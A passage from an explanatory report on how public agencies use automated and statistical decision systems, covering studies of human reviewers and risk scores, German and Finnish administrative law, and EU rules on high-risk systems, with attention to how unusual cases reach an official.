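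Flagged claims from non-UK nationals were about as likely to be rejected as flagged claims from UK nationals, which meets one common standard of fairness. However, a larger share of honest non-UK claimants may still have faced a review. The comparison also assumes that a flag was right whenever an employee rejected the claim. Age was the only protected characteristic that DWP could measure, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. A council would have the same difficulty with small groups.

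The model's direct benefits seem modest. It led staff to reject about 7,000 requests over three years and saved less than £5 million, according to a letter from the then permanent secretary to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. According to the letter, the department's controls as a whole indirectly prevented much more fraud.

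A council that wants a novelty score to help claimants should not share it with its fraud team. When the council refers a claim to an official, it could explain that the system's data includes few similar claims, list the unusual fields and ask the official to look for missing facts. It should also delete the flag once an official has decided the claim, so that an unusual household is not left with a record that makes it look suspicious.

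### Do reviewers notice wrong scores?

In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the child-abuse risk score to show some wrong values to the staff who screen calls. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the resulting decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). According to a summary in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), the staff changed their behaviour in response to the tool but recognised its mistakes in many cases.

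Noticing mistakes takes effort that agencies may not plan for. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha spent two years observing a child-welfare agency. They found that when algorithms disrupted procedures and decisions, caseworkers had to do extra "repair work" with little time and limited resources. They also cite research by Kawakami and colleagues in Allegheny County, where staff were told little about how the county's algorithmic score worked. Staff considered the score unreliable and made a collective game of learning how it behaved. One simple tool at the agency Saxena and Guha observed did lead to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

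The best evidence that people and a score can improve on each other comes from a randomised trial in a US county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied teams of about five social workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random part of the 4,681 cases, the teams could choose to consult a score from 1 to 20, which used past child-welfare records to estimate the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The teams consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

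Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. The teams did not simply follow the score, and their notes suggest that it directed their discussions towards information it did not contain, such as family structure and recent changes in circumstances. The gains were concentrated in complex cases, including those where workers expressed uncertainty. Gaps in harm between groups of children also halved, but these differences were not statistically significant.

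Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting an algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically impossible. Unlike in a referral system, the score was available for every case in the treatment group, typical or not, and no detector flagged the cases that the score might fit badly. About 30% of the cases had no earlier child-welfare history for the score to use. A council could copy the group discussion for its most unusual claims, but hardly for all 575.

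### When the model withholds its answer

Calculations of how well people and models work together often assume that officials decide referred cases exactly as they would without a model. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption by asking participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers had selected them so that its predictions were right only half the time.

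Each participant judged 20 photographs under each of four conditions: with the model's prediction, with a message that the model had deferred, with both, or with neither. Participants were significantly more accurate when they saw only the message. The message may have made them look harder, while a prediction could have misled them.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less reassuring result in medicine. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. A model scored each cause separately, and the clinicians chose treatments. One group saw all the scores, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong score and a few correct ones.

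On these difficult decisions, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without the model and 50% when they saw its wrong scores. Withholding the scores restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message failed to give needed treatments significantly more often than those working without a model. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice.

The clinicians in this group had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken a missing score as a sign that nothing was wrong, especially when they could see scores for the other causes. The photograph experiment had only one question, so there was no other answer for comparison. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so a real detector would leave more wrong scores on the screen.

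A similar problem could arise if the council's system accepted a claimant's rent and household size but referred the question of whether the household needed an extra bedroom to officials. They might refuse it more often than they would without the system. The council could avoid this by hiding all the system's recommendations for a referred claim. It should also compare award rates for identical test claims with and without the referral message, because overall accuracy might not reveal a shift from wrong awards to wrong refusals.

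### The objection to human oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that governments rely on people to oversee algorithms, which people generally cannot do well. Reviewers follow wrong advice and override good advice. Requiring their approval can therefore make a faulty system appear safe and shift the blame for its mistakes from the people who chose it to the staff who use it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

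An earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen supports the first part of this argument. Participants used risk scores to make decisions about loans and pretrial detention. According to Bondi and colleagues, participants made biased decisions and did not properly account for how well the model performed.

Grimon and Mills reply that the results of such online experiments may not carry over to complex social policy decisions. In their trial, professionals made real decisions, had information that the algorithm lacked, and discussed each case with colleagues. The Allegheny County staff's recognition of wrong scores is further evidence that oversight does not have to fail. But neither result shows that an official working alone through a long queue of benefit claims would do as well. Green's demand for evidence also still holds, since a randomised trial of the actual tool with its actual users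 is a good example of what he asks for.

For novel claims, the value of human review depends on the detector as well as the official. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of novel claims and 4% of ordinary ones, and that officials reviewing flagged claims correct 70% of its wrong decisions but wrongly change 5% of its right ones. If the detector flags 80% of novel claims, officials correct about 36 decisions a month and wrongly change about 26. If it flags only 16%, they correct about 18 and wrongly change about 24, so review adds more errors than it removes.

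An official who changes 5% of correct decisions to wrong ones is not especially careless, but that rate does damage because the queue contains 495 ordinary claims. The council could measure how often each official corrects the model's wrong recommendations and how often they overturn its right ones by adding closed claims with known correct decisions to their work, with a mix of right and wrong recommendations.

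## What does the law require when a case does not fit the automated process?

The law can require a public body to have an official examine a claim even if officials introduce more errors than they correct. Under administrative law in many countries, an authority is expected to consider each person's circumstances, because a rule that suits most people may be unjust to someone whose situation the people who wrote it never considered. German lawyers call this principle *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or fairness in the individual case. An automated system applies the same procedure to every record, so legislators who permit such systems have to decide which decisions the systems may make and how an unusual case can reach an official.

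*Germany*, a survey of German law on automated decisions (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), contrasts tax assessments, which are mostly routine, with police measures, which can interfere so strongly with people's rights that officials must analyse each situation. German authorities must also investigate the facts of a case themselves, including facts that favour the person concerned. A program that reads only the fields on a form cannot do this because it misses any fact that has no field.

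### Which decisions may a computer make in Germany?

Since 2017, German federal law has allowed authorities to issue some decisions without human involvement. The conditions differ between general administration, tax and welfare, which each have their own procedural code.

| Code | When an authority may fully automate a decision | How a person can add an unusual fact |
|---|---|---|
| General administration (sections 35a and 24(1)) | A specific law permits it, and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement | The authority must consider the fact, but the code sets no method for submitting it |
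| Tax (sections 155(4) and 150(7)) | There is no reason for an official to handle the individual case | A special field in the tax return |
| Welfare (section 31a) | There is no reason for an official to handle the individual case | As in general administration |

Section 35a is the strictest of these rules. An authority has discretion if the law lets it choose between outcomes, and a margin of judgement if the courts only partly review its view of whether a condition is met. A legislature could let a computer apply a savings limit of £16,000, because the limit leaves the authority no choice, but an official would have to decide claims on a hardship fund from which officials may help people as they see fit.

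Some decisions are harder to classify. An algorithm can hardly assess whether a "prevailing public interest" exists, even though the authority has no discretion there because courts can fully review the question. In other cases, officials may formally have discretion but only one lawful option in practice, and then automation may be allowed. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name only two practical examples of fully automated decisions under the general rules: broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration.

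Section 35a sorts decisions by type, so an unusual case of a suitable type can still go through automatically. Section 24(1) is meant to protect the person in such a case. It requires an authority that uses automation to consider facts the person has supplied if they matter to the individual case and the automatic procedure would not find them. Suppose the woman who fled a violent partner applied to a German office and described her second rent in a letter. Even if the application form had room for only one rent, the office would have to consider the letter. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer add that the duty covers only facts that could affect the decision, since the purpose of automation is efficiency.

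The duty does not help her if she never mentions the second rent. Even if she does, someone has to match her letter to her claim before the system decides it, and the general and welfare codes do not prescribe how. Most legal scholars consider a fully automated decision made without the legal basis required by section 35a unlawful but usually not void, so the claimant has to notice the problem and contest the decision.

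### How does a German tax return reach an official?

Tax offices assess returns automatically unless there is a reason for an official to step in. One possible reason is a warning from the risk management system, a program that checks each return for signs of lost revenue. The official translation of the law, the Federal Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal Code of Germany*, lists four minimum requirements for these systems in section 88(5):

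1. The system must select enough cases at random for officials to review comprehensively.
2. Officials must review the cases that the system singles out.
3. Officials must be able to choose further cases for comprehensive review themselves.
4. The authorities must regularly check whether the system is fulfilling its purpose.

The authorities must not publish details of the system if this could endanger consistent and lawful taxation. However, an audit of one German state, Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), shows that the system issues a warning when, for example, a taxpayer declares an item for the first time or a figure differs greatly from the previous year's. A professional body's guidance, Steuerberaterkammer Köln's *Prüffelder Belegvorhaltepflicht sowie elektronische Belegeinreichung*, tells tax advisers to expect requests for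 evidence when a client first pays maintenance to a relative.

These are simple novelty rules, but they compare taxpayers with their own past instead of with other people. A benefit office with such a rule would notice a tenant who moves onto a boat, but not someone who has lived on one for ten years and reports the same figures each time, even though the office's model may have few similar cases to learn from. The program also looks for tax the state might lose, so it is not designed to find unusual taxpayers who pay too much.

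Rules of this kind depend on what their drafters thought to include. Sächsischer Rechnungshof's *Unterhaltsleistungen* (2023) examined tax relief in Saxony for people who support relatives. The law requires special evidence if the relative lives abroad, and the state's tax administration had told its staff to check such cases intensively. But the report found that the risk management system sent foreign cases to officials about as often as domestic ones.

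Random checks should reveal such gaps, because they include returns that the program would have passed. Rhineland-Palatinate selected 3% of income tax returns at random and later reduced this to 2%, the rate in other states. With more than 1.3 million assessments a year, 2% is at least 26,000 returns. The state's auditors examined 488 randomly selected assessments at four tax offices and found faulty handling in 293, or 60%. The faults included errors in the tax and failures to clarify the facts. Overall, the offices had set the tax more than €175,000 too low.

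Officials checked the random cases no more thoroughly than those in which they only had to follow up specific warnings. They took steps to establish the facts in only one case in five. This matters because the authorities rely mostly on random cases to evaluate the system. Suppose the program has missed an error in 50 of 1,000 randomly selected returns. If officials look closely at a fifth of the returns, they will find about ten of these errors and conclude that the program misses errors in 1% of returns instead of 5%.

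The state's tax administration replied that most of the cases predated new staff training and that results had since improved, but auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar weaknesses. A legal duty to check random cases therefore achieves little unless the authority also defines what a comprehensive check involves. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz found that no nationwide rule defined this.

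### Can people take their own case out of automation?

Section 150(7) of the Fiscal Code requires tax offices to let taxpayers ask for an official to handle their case. Income tax returns have included a free-text field for this purpose since the 2017 tax year, and an entry counts as a reason for an official to handle the case. The federal chamber of tax advisers (Bundessteuerberaterkammer) had campaigned for such a field. Its *Freitextfeld in Steuererklärungen* explains that taxpayers can use the field to ask for a closer look at a legal question or to state their disagreement with the authorities' interpretation of the law.

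The finance ministry reorganised the field in a circular of 29 December 2025. Taxpayers now enter a number under code 500 and explain it in an attachment. According to Grant Thornton's *New codes in tax return forms*, the numbers have the following meanings:

- 1: the taxpayer could not declare some relevant facts
- 2: the taxpayer deliberately departs from the authorities' legal view
- 3: the taxpayer wants an official to examine the facts in depth
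- 4: more than one of these applies

Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, thinks the third option suits returns that are complete and correct but would look odd without an explanation. For example, a company might claim an unusually large refund of value added tax after a one-off investment. By choosing this option, the company itself tells the tax office that its return is unusual.

The free-text field works only if taxpayers recognise that their case needs explaining. In *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld?*, Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys (2025) warn that although the field looks optional, taxpayers must provide extra information if they can tell that automatic processing would otherwise produce the wrong assessment. They may provide it in a separate letter, but the field is safer. Taxpayers do not know the program's criteria, so they cannot tell whether it would send their return to an official anyway.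 Those without an adviser may not know that an ordinary-looking entry will lead to a wrong assessment.

Using the field also has drawbacks. The form includes a warning about longer processing times, and a company may have to wait for its refund until an official has finished the review. Grant Thornton doubts whether tax offices have enough staff if many people use the field. It also sees a risk of criminal proceedings whether or not the taxpayer makes an entry. An empty field could look like deliberate concealment, while an entry triggers an in-depth check and could suggest that the taxpayer filed a return despite unresolved doubts. Auditors can also reach a different conclusion after an official has reviewed the return.

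The chamber of tax advisers is less worried. It argues that the field does not significantly increase advisers' liability, because leaving out a necessary cover letter could already lead to an accusation of tax evasion. It advises against making an entry in every return as a precaution, since this would defeat the purpose of automation and provoke a reaction from the authorities. These commentaries show how the field might fail, but none reports how many taxpayers use it or how often a review changes the result.

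A welfare claimant in arrears might leave such a field empty to avoid a delay, unless the office made provisional payments during the review.

### Finland automates only what needs no individual consideration

Finland's law on automated decisions took effect on 1 May 2023. An authority may decide a matter automatically only if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For instance, an official might decide whether mooring fees count as rent, and the computer would then calculate the benefit. Before using a new automated procedure, the authority must document its rules, check that they are lawful and issue a formal decision to adopt it.

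Agencies apply the law by listing the conditions for automation in advance. The patent and registration office, PRH, assesses which factors permit or prevent automation, and a staff member handles any case that does not meet the conditions. The transport agency, Traficom, automates a decision only if nothing in the case information requires separate investigation.

Under this approach, Finnish Customs automated about 3.6 million of its roughly 3.76 million decisions in 2022, or 96%, and left about 160,000 to officials. With a few exceptions, its system may only decide in the customer's favour. If customs does not accept a declaration, an official hears the customer and decides. The agency also uses risk criteria and random checks to send officials some cases that are suitable for automation. Canada's visa system has a similar limit on what it can decide, since it can approve an applicant's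 eligibility but cannot refuse an application.

Other Finnish agencies can issue automated refusals, but the person must be able to ask for a review. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* confirms that people can request a review after a negative decision and that the centre tells them how. This protects someone with an unusual case only after the refusal, and only if they request the review.

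Traficom and Finnish Customs both exclude learning systems from automated decisions. Neither explicitly says why, but the likely reason is that the law requires rules that people have defined in advance. Developers of a machine learning model choose its data and settings, but the computer calculates the link between records and outcomes, so no official has considered beforehand how the model should treat a boat dweller.

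The exclusion avoids that problem, but fixed rules can also go wrong. Adding up a claimant's wages for Universal Credit seemed to require no individual judgement, yet the British system produced irrational results for people like Danielle Johnson, whose employer sometimes paid her twice in one assessment period. A Finnish authority could make the same mistake if it did not foresee such cases when listing the conditions for automation.

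The exclusion might still allow a machine learning model that only detects novelty. The model would send extra cases to officials, while the fixed rules would continue to decide the others. It could not replace the conditions that officials set in advance, because a case with a low novelty score may still need individual consideration.

### What does the EU require of high-risk systems?

Both countries' rules must comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

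Article 22 can still apply when an official makes the final decision. In a case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if banks rely heavily on the score when they refuse loans. By the same reasoning, a council could not avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever its model recommends. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite the objection that heavy reliance is harder to prove than the absence of a human, which could weaken people's protection in practice.

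The EU's 2024 AI Act adds detailed duties for high-risk systems. Annex III lists many such systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Referring some cases to officials would not take a system off the list. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not a reason to exempt them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Programs that only carry out rules written by people generally fall outside the Act, so it may not cover systems like the one at Finnish Customs.

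Three of the Act's articles apply most directly to unusual cases. Article 9 requires the system's provider, usually its developer, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them throughout the system's life. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. A provider can easily foresee that some claimants will be of a kind it did not anticipate, although it is hard to list those kinds as risks beforehand.

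Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example with a backup plan. The article sets no minimum accuracy for rare groups. A council's model could be right on 96% of all claims but only 60% of boat dwellers' claims. The provider would then have to argue that this is appropriate.

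Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and disregard or override its output. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. The anomalies are those in the system's operation, so a wrong decision about a claimant with an unusual household might be one, but the claimant is not.

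None of the three articles mentions novelty detection or prescribes an equivalent method. A provider could try to meet their requirements with a detector, a narrow definition of routine claims, random checks or some combination. But an authority with no way to find cases its model handles badly would struggle to show that it has reduced a foreseeable risk. A detector would not be enough on its own, since officials may take the absence of a warning as evidence that the model is reliable.

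These duties do not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The rules for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

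An authority that starts using a model in 2027 could therefore run it for more than two years before having to comply with these articles. Adding a novelty detector might count as a significant change and make them apply sooner, which could discourage an authority from improving an old system.

The same regulation makes it easier to check whether a detector treats groups differently. It lets authorities and their suppliers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. DWP, which is outside the EU, lacked most such data when it examined its model for advances.

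### Three routes to an official

A case can reach an official because it meets a rule fixed in advance, because the person asks, or because a detector gives it a high novelty score. German tax offices use the first two routes and add random checks. Finnish agencies rely mainly on fixed rules. The table shows how each route could handle the housing-benefit council's four kinds of novelty.

| Kind of novelty | Rule fixed in advance | Request by the person | Statistical flag |
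|---|---|---|---|
| A value no past claim contains, such as a new tenancy type | Yes, with a list of past values and ranges | Only if the claimant sees a problem | Usually, but some detectors miss new categories |
| An unusual combination, such as the nineteen-year-old with four dependants | Only if someone foresaw the combination | Only if she knows that it matters | Sometimes, but other fields can hide it |
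| A missing fact, such as a second rent | Only by referring everyone with similar records | Yes, if she mentions it | No, unless other fields provide evidence of it |
| A familiar record with a new meaning, such as £12,000 in savings after the limit falls | Yes, if officials know about the change | Only if the claimant knows about it | No |

A fixed rule is the easiest to explain and challenge in court, if the authority publishes it. It can also handle a change in the law on the day it takes effect, before the council has any new outcomes to learn from. But a rule protects people only if it leads to someone examining their case. South Africa's bank check for grants was also a fixed rule, and it led to refusals.

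A statistical flag does not depend on an official foreseeing the case or the claimant doing anything, so it is most useful for combinations of circumstances that nobody listed and that claimants do not recognise as unusual. The nineteen-year-old may regard caring for her siblings as an ordinary family matter and not think to mention it. But if the detector misses her, she cannot know that the system compared her with quite different households.

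Only the person's own request brings in new information, but this route also depends most on the person's knowledge, confidence and language skills. People will seldom use it to report facts that count against them, so an authority still needs random checks.

Using several routes helps most if they miss different people. Suppose that, for some unusual combination, a rule finds 30% of cases, requests find 20% and a detector finds 40%. If the routes succeed independently, together they find 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 66%. For people who have a second rent but whose records are otherwise ordinary, the rule might find nobody and the detector would flag only 5%, its false alarm rate. If 20% of these people ask for an official, the total is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 24%. Raising that share to 60% with a clear question about second rents would bring the total to 62%, whereas doubling the detector's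 flag rate to 10% would bring it only to 28%.
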